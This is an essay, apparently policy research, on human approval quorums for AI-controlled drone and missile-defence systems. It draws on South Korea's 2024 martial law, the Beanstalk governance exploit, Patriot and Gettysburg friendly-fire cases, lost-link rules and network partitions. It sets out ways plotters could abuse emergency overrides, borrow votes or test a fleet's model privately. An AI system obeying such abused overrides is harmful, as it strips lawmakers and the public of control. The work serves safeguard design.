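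Soldiers began leaving the building soon after the vote, according to a timeline on the constitutional law blog ICONnect. More than three hours later, Yoon said on television that he would lift martial law as soon as the Cabinet had a quorum, which it lacked because of the early hour (Asia News Network's *South Korean President Yoon declares end to martial law after six-hour chaos*). The Cabinet approved lifting martial law at 4:30 a.m.

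The State Council's quorum therefore did not prevent martial law, but it gave Yoon a reason to delay ending it. An order to halt should take effect as soon as enough people have signed it. If it must also pass through a second body, the person it is meant to stop can wait for that body to assemble.

### The missing emergency

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. The court held that martial law requires a war or a comparable emergency that has actually occurred (*Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, The Asia Business Daily, in English). Yoon had cited the opposition's 22 impeachment motions, the laws it had passed and its cuts to the budget. The court found that only two impeachment cases were still in progress when he declared martial law and that none of the disputed laws had taken effect. The budget was for the following year and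 had passed only in committee.

Yoon had also cited suspicions of election fraud, but the court said that suspicions alone did not amount to a crisis. It rejected his claim that he had declared martial law only to warn the public, because he had used troops to obstruct the Assembly.

The judges also found the State Council meeting defective. Yoon had briefly told Han and nine others why he was declaring martial law, but had not said who would command it or given the members a chance to state their views. He had also failed to announce when and where martial law applied, or to notify the Assembly promptly.

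South Korea had false emergencies before this one. Won (2025) notes in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that the court cited abuses of martial law in 1952, 1971, 1972, 1979 and 1980. Anyone designing an override there should treat false declarations as common.

### A crisis made to order

A president can also try to create a real emergency. Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones to Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea into giving him a pretext for martial law. A trial court sentenced him to 30 years in prison, and on 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced this to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to thousands of balloons carrying rubbish from the North.

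If North Korea had fired on the South, the emergency would have been genuine, and an independent panel would have been right to declare it. But shelling from across the border is no reason to send soldiers into the parliament. Checking whether an emergency exists is therefore not enough, and dead-hand triggers have the same weakness. The emergency powers must also match the emergency.

### Who may declare an emergency

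Suppose that five of seven approvers must normally sign an order to an AI-controlled drone fleet, but in an emergency any two can. Let m be the normal threshold, e the emergency threshold, and d the number of people needed to declare an emergency. If the approvers themselves may declare it, the same conspirators can do both jobs, and a plot needs only

max(d, e)

people. With d and e both equal to two, two corrupt approvers are enough.

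If a separate body declares emergencies, and nobody sits on both, a plot needs d + e people. The override is then at least as hard to abuse as the normal procedure whenever

d + e ≥ m.

A separate panel of five people, any three of whom can declare an emergency, meets this condition, because three plus two is five. The override still saves time because the panel has to meet only once, and each order afterwards needs two signatures instead of five. If the panel is unreachable or refuses, the approvers can still use the normal procedure, so the override never makes a legitimate order harder to issue.

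In South Korea both numbers were effectively one, and Yoon was that person in both cases. Requiring the Assembly's consent in advance would have stopped him, since the opposition held a majority. But the Assembly took about two and a half hours to vote even with its members hurrying, which might be too long if artillery were hitting Seoul. A small panel could authorize emergency action by telephone, and the Assembly could confirm or cancel it later that day.

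The formula treats every person as equally hard to corrupt. If the president appoints the panel, its three votes may add very little protection. The panel's members should also have no power over the fleet and no prospect of more power if they declare an emergency.

### Two overrides enforced by software

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project on the Ethereum blockchain, had an emergency procedure that nobody had to justify using. Its users governed it by voting in proportion to their deposits. An ordinary proposal took several days of voting, but one with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send himself the project's funds and waited a day. He then took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, and deposited the money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes. His proposal passed at once,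 and he took the funds and repaid the loan.

Even a two-thirds threshold gave Beanstalk little protection when someone could borrow the votes for a few seconds. The equivalent in a government would be an official who could appoint temporary approvers during an emergency. One remedy is to count only approvers who held their seats before anyone proposed the order. Beanstalk would also have lost much less if its emergency procedure had only been able to pause the system, because the attacker could then have frozen the money but not taken it.

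Arbitrum, another blockchain network, handles emergencies through a 12-member Security Council elected by its token holders. Ordinary changes to the network must go through a public vote and waiting periods, but the council can make an urgent change without them if at least nine members approve. Borrowing votes for a few seconds would not help an attacker, who would need nine members already on the council.

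That threshold lets any four members block an urgent repair. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, at least four will be unreachable about 2.6 per cent of the time. That risk seems acceptable for a software flaw, because the slower procedure is still available.

A government could copy this by letting six of seven approvers waive the three-day wait before an approver's replacement key takes effect. A higher threshold suits emergencies in which the approvers are alive and reachable, but a bombing that kills some of them or cuts them off requires a lower one.

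### Limited powers

South Korean law limited what Yoon could do under martial law. It gave him no power to suspend the Assembly, and it protected lawmakers from arrest unless the police caught them committing a crime. His proclamation banned the Assembly's activities anyway. Some soldiers and police officers acted on his orders, so the law protected lawmakers only to the extent that others were deliberately slow to obey.

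Software could enforce such a limit more consistently. For example, it could keep armed drones operating under an emergency override out of the streets around the parliament, the courts and the approvers' homes. A plotter might then cordon off the bridges leading to the parliament, so the limit would have to cover those routes too. The limit would also prevent the drones from responding if foreign troops occupied the parliament. Human soldiers could respond instead, or the drones could enter if the full quorum approved.

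The emergency powers should also not allow changes to the approvers, their keys or the override itself. Otherwise a plotter who meets the lower approval threshold once can make his advantage permanent.

### Automatic expiry

In South Korea, martial law continues until the Assembly votes to end it. A president can therefore prolong it by keeping at least 150 members from voting, which gives him a strong reason to seal the building. If martial law instead needed 151 votes to continue past 24 hours, sealing the building would guarantee that it ended.

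Automatic expiry after 24 hours would not have changed the outcome in December 2024, because martial law lasted only six hours. Expiry is useful when lawmakers cannot reach the chamber. But a plotter can do a great deal in 24 hours, including arresting his opponents, and he could declare a new emergency when the old one lapsed. A second declaration within, say, a month should need the legislature's approval in advance.

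If extending an emergency requires a vote, a foreign enemy could end the emergency by bombing the parliament. The fleet would then go back to needing five signatures during an invasion. Authority to intercept missiles should therefore continue without a vote. For powers that could be used against the public, a president prolonging them seems more dangerous than losing them too soon.

### Punishment after the event

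In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and gave his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, 30 years (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). Yoon has appealed, and a ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (News, *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence*, 2026). His only final sentence in the martial law cases is seven years, which the Supreme Court upheld in July 2026 for offences that included using his guards to resist arrest and violating Cabinet members' right to deliberate (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). The members whose right he violated included the nine he had called too late or not at all.

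The courts have found it harder to decide the case of Han, who helped assemble the quorum. The trial court sentenced him to 23 years, finding that he had convened only the minimum number of ministers needed to make the declaration formally valid (JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*). An appeals court reduced the sentence to 15 years. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by nine votes to three that prosecutors had not proved he called the meeting to help Yoon (KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). It sent the case back but left in place the findings that he had lied under oath and helped falsify the proclamation.

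Han said he wanted the ministers to be there so that they could dissuade Yoon. The dissenting justices replied that he had only secured a quorum. Both readings are possible because all ministers who attended counted toward the quorum, whether they came to object or to help. A command quorum that counts only signatures, not attendance, avoids this problem.

Better records would also make review easier. After the declaration, Yoon's staff drew up a proclamation for Han and Kim to sign, to make it look as though the proper procedure had been followed. The document was later destroyed. A command system could prevent people from adding signatures afterwards by rejecting any order that was not already recorded, with its time and signatures, in a log held by several institutions.

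Punishment deters a president only if he expects the courts to survive his attempt. Yoon's government had tried to locate a former chief justice for possible arrest. Even with the courts intact, removing Yoon took four months. The first attempt to impeach him, on 7 December, failed because his party boycotted the vote and left the Assembly five members short of the 200 it needed.

### If machines had sealed the parliament

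The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Some troops bound for an election commission building slowed down or stopped at motorway rest areas. Machines that obeyed only the president would not have slowed down or stopped. The table compares such machines with ones built to enforce the legal checks.

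| Check | What happened in 2024 | Machines that obey only the president | Machines that enforce the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countersignatures | Yoon went ahead without them | The same | They do not deploy |
| Access to the chamber | 190 members got in | Perhaps too few get in | They stay away from the parliament |
| Vote to lift martial law | Soldiers soon began to leave | They stay until the president recalls them | They leave once 151 members have signed |
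| Review by the courts | The court removed Yoon after four months | The court may be sealed off too | The log preserves the evidence |

Drones might have been fast enough to change the result. The helicopters arrived more than an hour after the declaration, when many lawmakers were on their way to the National Assembly or already there. Drones stationed in Seoul could have surrounded the building within minutes. Citizens could still have gathered outside, but drones would not have felt the shame that can make a young conscript lower his rifle in front of a crowd.

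The withdrawal would have been at least as vulnerable. Soldiers started to leave about three hours before Yoon accepted the vote, presumably because they or their commanders thought the vote bound them. A fleet that obeyed only the president would have stayed for those hours, with 190 lawmakers inside the National Assembly.

AI systems might also have done better than the soldiers. A system trained to follow the law might have refused to enter the parliament, whereas some of the soldiers broke in. But people hesitate to different degrees, so even a plotter with many obedient soldiers may find that too few carry out his orders. If every drone runs the same model, the whole fleet may refuse or comply together. Yoon could also have tested the model's response in private beforehand, which he could not do with an army.

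The safest change would be to let lawmakers halt the fleet remotely. If each of the 300 held a signing key, 151 of them could order the drones to withdraw without reaching the chamber. They might have done so well before 1 a.m. A plotter would then have to keep 150 members across the country from signing, instead of closing one building. He could try to cut their communications or seize their keys. A foreign enemy might also try to forge a halt during an invasion, but that would take 151 keys, and the halt could be limited to forces operating inside the country so that air defences at the border kept working.

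## Missile defence and the seconds available for approval

South Korea's lawmakers took about two and a half hours to vote down martial law. An air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire, and the crew of a gun that shoots down rockets may have a few seconds. An approval threshold that works well when approvers have hours could leave a city undefended if they must all answer before a missile lands.

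### How much time remains for people

The time available for approval is whatever is left of the threat's flight after the defenders have done everything else:

time for people = time to impact − detection and identification − time to act.

When the response is interception, the time needed to act includes the interceptor's flight. If the response is retaliation, it is the time needed to send the order and launch the missiles.

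In Blair's timeline for launch on warning, the president has about seven minutes to decide, because the first warheads land after 27 minutes and the steps before and after his decision take about ten minutes each. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) cites an estimate that late in the Cold War 90 per cent of Minuteman missiles could launch within three minutes of a valid order, so fast crews might give the president a few more minutes. But missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive in half the time, and the same steps would leave no time for a decision.

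Ford stresses that having the option to launch this quickly is different from having a policy of doing so. The United States and Russia both keep submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so a president who runs out of time may still be able to respond. An air-defence crew can't respond later, because an interceptor is useless once the missile has landed.

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, can intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile fired to its full range R stays in the air for about √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 300 km that is 247 seconds, but most of that time passes before the battery's radar can detect the missile. If the radar first detects it 100 km away, about 65 seconds remain. Suppose that identification takes 10 seconds, the interceptor flies for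 20 seconds, and it must hit the missile 10 seconds before impact to keep debris away from the target. The crew then has 25 seconds to approve the launch.

A rocket fired from 5 km away at 300 metres per second arrives in about 17 seconds. If a close-in gun takes four seconds to detect and identify the rocket and five to aim, fire and hit it at a safe distance, people have about eight seconds to approve the shot.

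| Threat | Time to impact | Detection and identification | Time to act | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 27 min | 10 min | 10 min | 7 min |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | 247 s | 192 s | 30 s | 25 s |
| Rocket fired from 5 km | 17 s | 4 s | 5 s | 8 s |

The first row follows Blair's timeline, and the other two use round numbers for illustration. Small drones are harder to place in the table because the time available depends on how far away the crew first sees them. If the gun needs the same nine seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second leaves people about 90 seconds if the crew sees it at 5 km, but only 11 at 1 km.

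Militaries have long let machines act within these limits. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, notes that the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and Patriot can all select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so no approvals are needed and the halt threshold is one.

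### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the battery crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an automatic identification friend or foe (IFF) radio challenge, and the aircraft did not reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the aircraft's misclassification as a missile to its destruction at three minutes.

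The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and few of them arose during that minute. Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery lacked the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use, and the aircraft's equipment for the other had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not taken the Patriot batteries into account.

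US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules were one of the causes.

A second approver's chance of saving the Tornado would have depended on where he sat. Someone beside the crew would have seen the same symbol and had the same training, but someone at battalion headquarters might have noticed that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's IFF was working. The inquiry thought that a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring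 battery, so the crew was badly placed to get an outside opinion.

Delay alone might have prevented the shootdown, even without a second opinion. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But waiting would be a poor rule against a real anti-radiation missile, because the crew would be its target.

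### The second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a check by keeping the launchers on standby, Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the service's later work on how Patriot crews stay alert, writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

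On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he had forgotten or did not know that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor, finding no missile, homed in on the jet.

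The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and the centre ordered two launches. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's is more detailed and explains how a check meant to prevent a launch could trigger one, but the official summary may rest on evidence he does not discuss. If Hawley is right, the director gave an approval without knowing what it would do. An AI command system should therefore show each approver what their approval will immediately do, including whether it is the last one needed.

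On either account, agreement among several sites made the error worse. Central Command found that the matching reports left the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. A rule requiring two of the three sites to agree would not have saved White, because all three were wrong.

A small error rate was enough to make such mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. If Patriot mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A second check that catches nine in ten false alarms would reduce the expected number to about 0.4, but it may catch none if it relies on the same radar track.

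The check could also reject real attacks. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. Wrongly rejecting even one of them could have been disastrous, because commanders feared chemical warheads.

After White's death, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask for approval. Patriot fired at no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but Iraq also happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so the rule's effect on missile defence was not tested.

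### Errors in the Red Sea and Kuwait

Having more people present does not guarantee a second opinion. On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier it was escorting. One missile narrowly missed. The other hit a jet, and both people aboard ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified that jet as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group.

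*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training and failed equipment as well as the night's mistakes. People throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs, kept quiet about concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). The investigation put most of the blame on the captain and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Examiner, *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*).

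Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that several people tried to stop the engagement, but the crew ignored or did not hear their calls to cease fire. Letting one or a few people order a halt does little good if they can only call for it over a busy circuit. The order should go directly to the weapon and stop it before anyone debates the decision. But if a ship really is under attack, a mistaken halt could be as deadly as a mistaken shot.

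On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly destroyed three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian drone attack. All six crew members ejected. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). If the sources are right, one person made all three errors, and removing the machine from the decision would not have prevented them.

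### How waiting grows with the threshold

Suppose five approvers receive a request at the same time and answer independently, with response times that are exponentially distributed and average 60 seconds. An approver who has not yet answered then has the same chance of answering in the next second, however long they have already taken.

With five people still to answer, replies arrive at an average rate of five a minute, so the first takes 12 seconds. Four people then remain, and the next reply takes another 15 seconds on average. The third takes 20 more, the fourth 30 and the fifth 60. The average wait for the third answer is therefore

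12 + 15 + 20 = 47 seconds,

and for the fifth it is 137 seconds. In general, if each of n approvers averages μ seconds, the average wait for m answers is

μ × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1)).

Averages can mislead when there is a deadline. The chance that one approver answers within T seconds is

p = 1 − e^(−T/μ),

which is 63 per cent when T and μ are both 60. The chance that at least three of five do so is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five answers:

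10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.74.

The probability that all five answer in time is p⁵, or about 0.10. The next table repeats this calculation for the times in the earlier budget and for the Tornado crew's minute.

| Time limit | At least one of five answers | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 49% | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 25 seconds | 88% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 60 seconds | 99% | 74% | 10% |
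| 7 minutes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

In missile defence, an approval that arrives after the deadline is as useless as one that never arrives. With a one-minute limit, each of the five approvers in this example has a 37 per cent chance of missing the deadline, even though all of them are honest and at their desks. A corrupt approver can withhold approval by reading slowly, and deliberate delay is much harder to prove than a refusal.

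The exponential model is optimistic because it assumes that some people answer within two seconds. If everyone first needs 20 seconds to read the request, only 40 of the 60 seconds remain for the random delay, and the chance of three answers falls from 74 to 47 per cent. Approvers may also all be slow at the same time, for instance at four in the morning.

If two approvers both had to sign, they would answer within a minute only 40 per cent of the time. This rule might well have saved the Tornado, but it would also have stopped the crew from firing at most real missiles in time.

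One remedy is to recruit more approvers without raising the threshold. With nine approvers instead of five, the chance of three answers within a minute rises to about 98 per cent. But a plotter could then recruit any of 84 groups of three, instead of any of ten, and separate groups could approve contradictory orders. Another remedy is to keep five approvers and have them answer faster. If each took about 27 seconds on average, three of the five would answer within a minute 99 per cent of the time. That speed probably requires duty officers who do little else.

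Superiors can also press approvers to hurry. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials in a memorandum of 5 November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force. This could expose pointless delays, but an official who refuses a request creates a record against himself, while one who approves it does so only if something goes wrong. Approvers for a command quorum need protection from this pressure, at least when they refuse.

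### Approving rules instead of shots

When deadlines are short, the usual solution is to approve the rules beforehand and let the machine decide on each shot. A quorum might give the guns around a city a 90-day authorization to fire at objects of a certain size and speed inside a defined zone if no friendly aircraft is nearby. Its members could spend a week deciding on these rules, and the guns would still fire in time because no shot would need separate approval.

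Elise Annett and James Giordano support the general idea in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that asking a person to approve a particular strike comes too late, because software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They would build commanders' intentions and limits into the software from the start. But an intention such as "protect the city" is much harder for approvers to check than a zone on a map, and turning it into numerical weights gives whoever chooses the weights a great deal of power.

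Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, is more cautious about dangerous actions. He would let a system gather data or reposition itself freely, but require a person to authorize a strike that risked irreversible harm. The system would wait a limited time for approval, then abort if none came. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce these limits, so that an enemy who deceived the model could not bypass them by doing so.

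Aborting by default would be dangerous when a gun is defending a city, but the two proposals are compatible if the approvers decide in advance which rule applies to which actions. That division would matter far more if the Pentagon moved to the future described in its 2026 targeting doctrine, in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

Officials had settled the classification criteria and the rules of engagement before the Tornado was shot down, and the Patriot crew followed them. Having a quorum approve the same rules in advance would have changed nothing unless its members examined them. With a week to do so, they could have used recorded flights to check how often a landing aircraft would match the criteria, and narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

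Approvers could also attach conditions that the system checks for itself. A battery might lose its authority to fire automatically at anything that could be a crewed aircraft whenever its IFF codes were missing or its data link was down. An enemy could then weaken the defence by jamming the link, but the battery could still fire at objects too fast to be aircraft. (The F/A-18 might have died anyway, since its killers were shooting at a false ballistic missile.)

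The Defense Science Board and Hawley disagree about how much operators can add. The Board wanted more operator involvement and control, because automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. Hawley agrees that crews trusted Patriot too much, but he thinks people are very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in during an emergency. In his view, a system run by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile salvos, which could overwhelm human operators. His evidence suggests that supervisors will often fail to correct bad rules, which makes careful rules more important.

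### What this does to the risk of collusion

Advance approval doesn't change how many corrupt approvers it takes to pass a bad order, but it lets them do more with each one. If five of seven approvers must sign every shot, five conspirators get one shot each time they sign, but if they approve a standing rule, the weapons may fire thousands of times before anyone revokes it. A standing rule should therefore have at least as high an approval threshold as a single attack, and its expiry date matters more than a single order's.

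If the approvers authorise firing rules in advance, someone who can alter the boundaries of a zone, add a target class or feed false tracks to the radar may cause a shot without recruiting any of them. Changes to the rules should therefore require the quorum's approval, and the sensors need the same protection as the signing keys.

These risks are tolerable for interceptors partly because shooting down rockets is of little use in a coup. A plotter needs to occupy buildings, arrest opponents, control broadcasts and keep troops loyal, which takes hours. In Seoul, more than an hour passed between Yoon's declaration and the arrival of the helicopters. A legitimate government that wanted to move armed drones into its capital could nearly always wait ten minutes for signatures. In the example above, all five approvers would answer within that time more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Requiring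 many approvals for such orders would therefore slow them very little, provided that the approvers are reachable.

A plotter might, however, want to shoot down an aircraft carrying the opposition leader, and a standing rule to protect the airspace over the capital could allow this within seconds. Excluding anything that could be a crewed aircraft from the rule would help, although Patriot misclassified the Tornado as a missile because of the way it descended.

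The more general objection is that escalation can turn a defensive emergency into an offensive one. Suppose a neighbour fires rockets at the capital. The guns destroy most of them under standing rules, but their ammunition is running out, and only an attack on the launchers will stop the bombardment. If a launcher drives away two minutes after firing, and approvers take one minute each on average, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least three of five will answer in time. If they need five minutes on average to consider an attack on another country, the chance falls to 20 per cent. The government will then want to approve such attacks in advance too, so a rule meant for shooting down rockets will become authority to start a war.

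A president who wanted emergency powers might also welcome the bombardment or provoke it. He could ask for armed drones over the capital for air defence and later give them another task. The standing rule should therefore cover only particular weapons and targets, and say that nothing approved under it authorizes fire at the ground. That would keep the drones from firing on a crowd under their air-defence authority, but the decision about the launchers would be just as urgent.

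Launch on warning is the extreme case, because the most destructive order a government can give may also be among the most urgent. By the figures above, five people can answer within seven minutes if all of them are at their posts, but they are much less likely to find out in that time whether the warning is true.

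## Jammed links and divided command networks

Even a quick approval is useless if it cannot reach the weapons. A jammer can cut a drone off from everyone who commands it, and a severed cable can split the approvers into groups that cannot talk to each other, which engineers call a partition. Approvers in one group usually can't tell whether those in another are dead, busy or issuing their own orders.

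### Drones that lose their pilots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made lost links routine. Small attack drones there often send video to a pilot and receive steering commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out those signals with noise on the same frequencies. The jammer has a large advantage when the drone is near its target because, in open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is on a tank 100 m from it, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times as strong at the drone. Pilots can switch frequencies or relay their signals through a second drone, but the link is still hardest to keep over the last few hundred metres, partly because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends.

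Some drones replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot can steer until impact. But the drone can't fly further than the length of its fibre, which also adds weight and can snag or break.

Other drones complete the attack by themselves. Typically the pilot marks a target on his screen, and software on the drone then tracks it and steers towards it, with or without a link. If the link fails 300 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, it flies without the pilot's control for 12 seconds. A person has already chosen the target and decided to attack it, but the software steers and determines whether the object in the picture is still the one the pilot marked. If a marked tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out, the software may follow the tractor, and without a link nobody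 can correct the mistake.

Long-range drones may fly most of their route without a link, but a person has normally picked the building they will hit. No person picks the specific target when a drone searches an area and attacks anything its software recognizes as a tank. Outsiders can't easily establish how often either army has used such a weapon without supervision.

### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

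US policy once had an explicit rule for this situation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, meaning weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. If communications failed or degraded, such a weapon could not select and attack targets that had "not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". Under this rule, a drone that lost its link could have finished its pilot's attack on a marked tank but could not have gone looking for another.

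That sentence does not appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text. The closest remaining rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain more input from an operator. A weapon without a link cannot obtain input, so it must break off when it can no longer stay within its limits. Until then it may continue, which could mean hours for a jammed weapon with generous limits.

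In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the changes he considered most significant. The missing sentence was not among them. Its removal may matter little, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets when its link failed would count as autonomous. Unless it fell under an exception, mainly for supervised defensive weapons and non-lethal ones, three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before it entered service. The 2012 directive also allowed such a drone if three officials approved it. Engineers have, however, lost a simple test, which was to cut the link and check that the weapon selects no new targets.

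The 2023 directive clarifies that an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" in advance, but not a type of tank. Scharre considers this its most significant clarification. An operator who expects jamming and has seen a column of tanks can therefore send a drone after that column, but an order to attack any tank of a certain model would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

The directive is less clear about supervised defensive weapons, which fire by themselves while an operator watches and can intervene. The 2012 version exempted these from senior review only if people were in the same place, where they could shut the weapons down by hand. The 2023 version lets the operator supervise over a network. If the network fails, there may be nobody nearby to switch the weapon off. The directive requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon even when it fails, and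 it lists jamming as a cause of failure. The text doesn't say that a jammed weapon must stop itself, though a strict reader could conclude that it must.

Because all three officials must agree, the senior review is a three-of-three quorum, although it approves designs, not orders. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and any one of four officials can request the waiver. In 2012 the three reviewers had to request it together. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

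Human Rights Watch also criticized the Pentagon for deleting a requirement to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unnamed Pentagon official said the change was for technical accuracy. The 2023 directive elsewhere requires protection against unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording may be better for lost links, since a jammer interferes with a drone without controlling it.

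It is unclear whether the revision that NSPM-11 ordered for September 2026 restores the old rule. In a letter, Gallego (2026) worried that the revision might shorten testing. Shorter testing would be especially risky for lost-link behaviour, because faults may stay hidden until an enemy starts jamming.

### Refuse to answer or risk contradiction

The directive deals with one weapon and its operator. When a whole command network splits, no design can keep every part of it both working and in agreement. Gilbert and Lynch proved a general version of this in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). Their result is known as the CAP theorem, after three properties:

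- Consistency means that every answer reflects the latest completed update, as if there were only one copy of the data.
- Availability means that every working computer eventually answers each request it receives.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

Under the theorem, no system can have all three properties. Suppose an eastern and a western base each store the fleet's current order, "attack". The link between them fails, and the approvers change the order to "hold" at the eastern base. Availability requires the eastern base to accept the change. A drone then asks the western base for its orders. That base has received no message about the change, so it cannot tell whether the order has changed. It can answer "attack", which is now wrong, or give no answer. Better software would not help, because the western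 base lacks the information it needs.

Nobody can choose to have a network that never fails, so the summary engineers often give of the theorem, "choose two of three", is misleading. Designers choose what the system does during a split, and they can choose differently for different kinds of orders. A base might refuse to confirm an order to bomb an airfield while still answering requests to intercept missiles.

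The theorem's definition of availability is also stricter than a government may need. It requires every working computer to answer, but a government might be satisfied if one side of the split could still act.

### Seven approvers in separate groups

When the network splits the approvers into groups, a majority threshold lets at most one group act. Suppose an order needs signatures from four of seven honest approvers. If the network splits them four and three, only the group of four can issue an order, and only if all its members agree. If it splits them three, two and two, no group can. Lowering the threshold to three would let the group of three act after the three-way split, but after a 4–3 split both groups could issue orders, which might contradict each other.

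| How the seven are split | Groups able to act, threshold 3 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3–3–1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–2–2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

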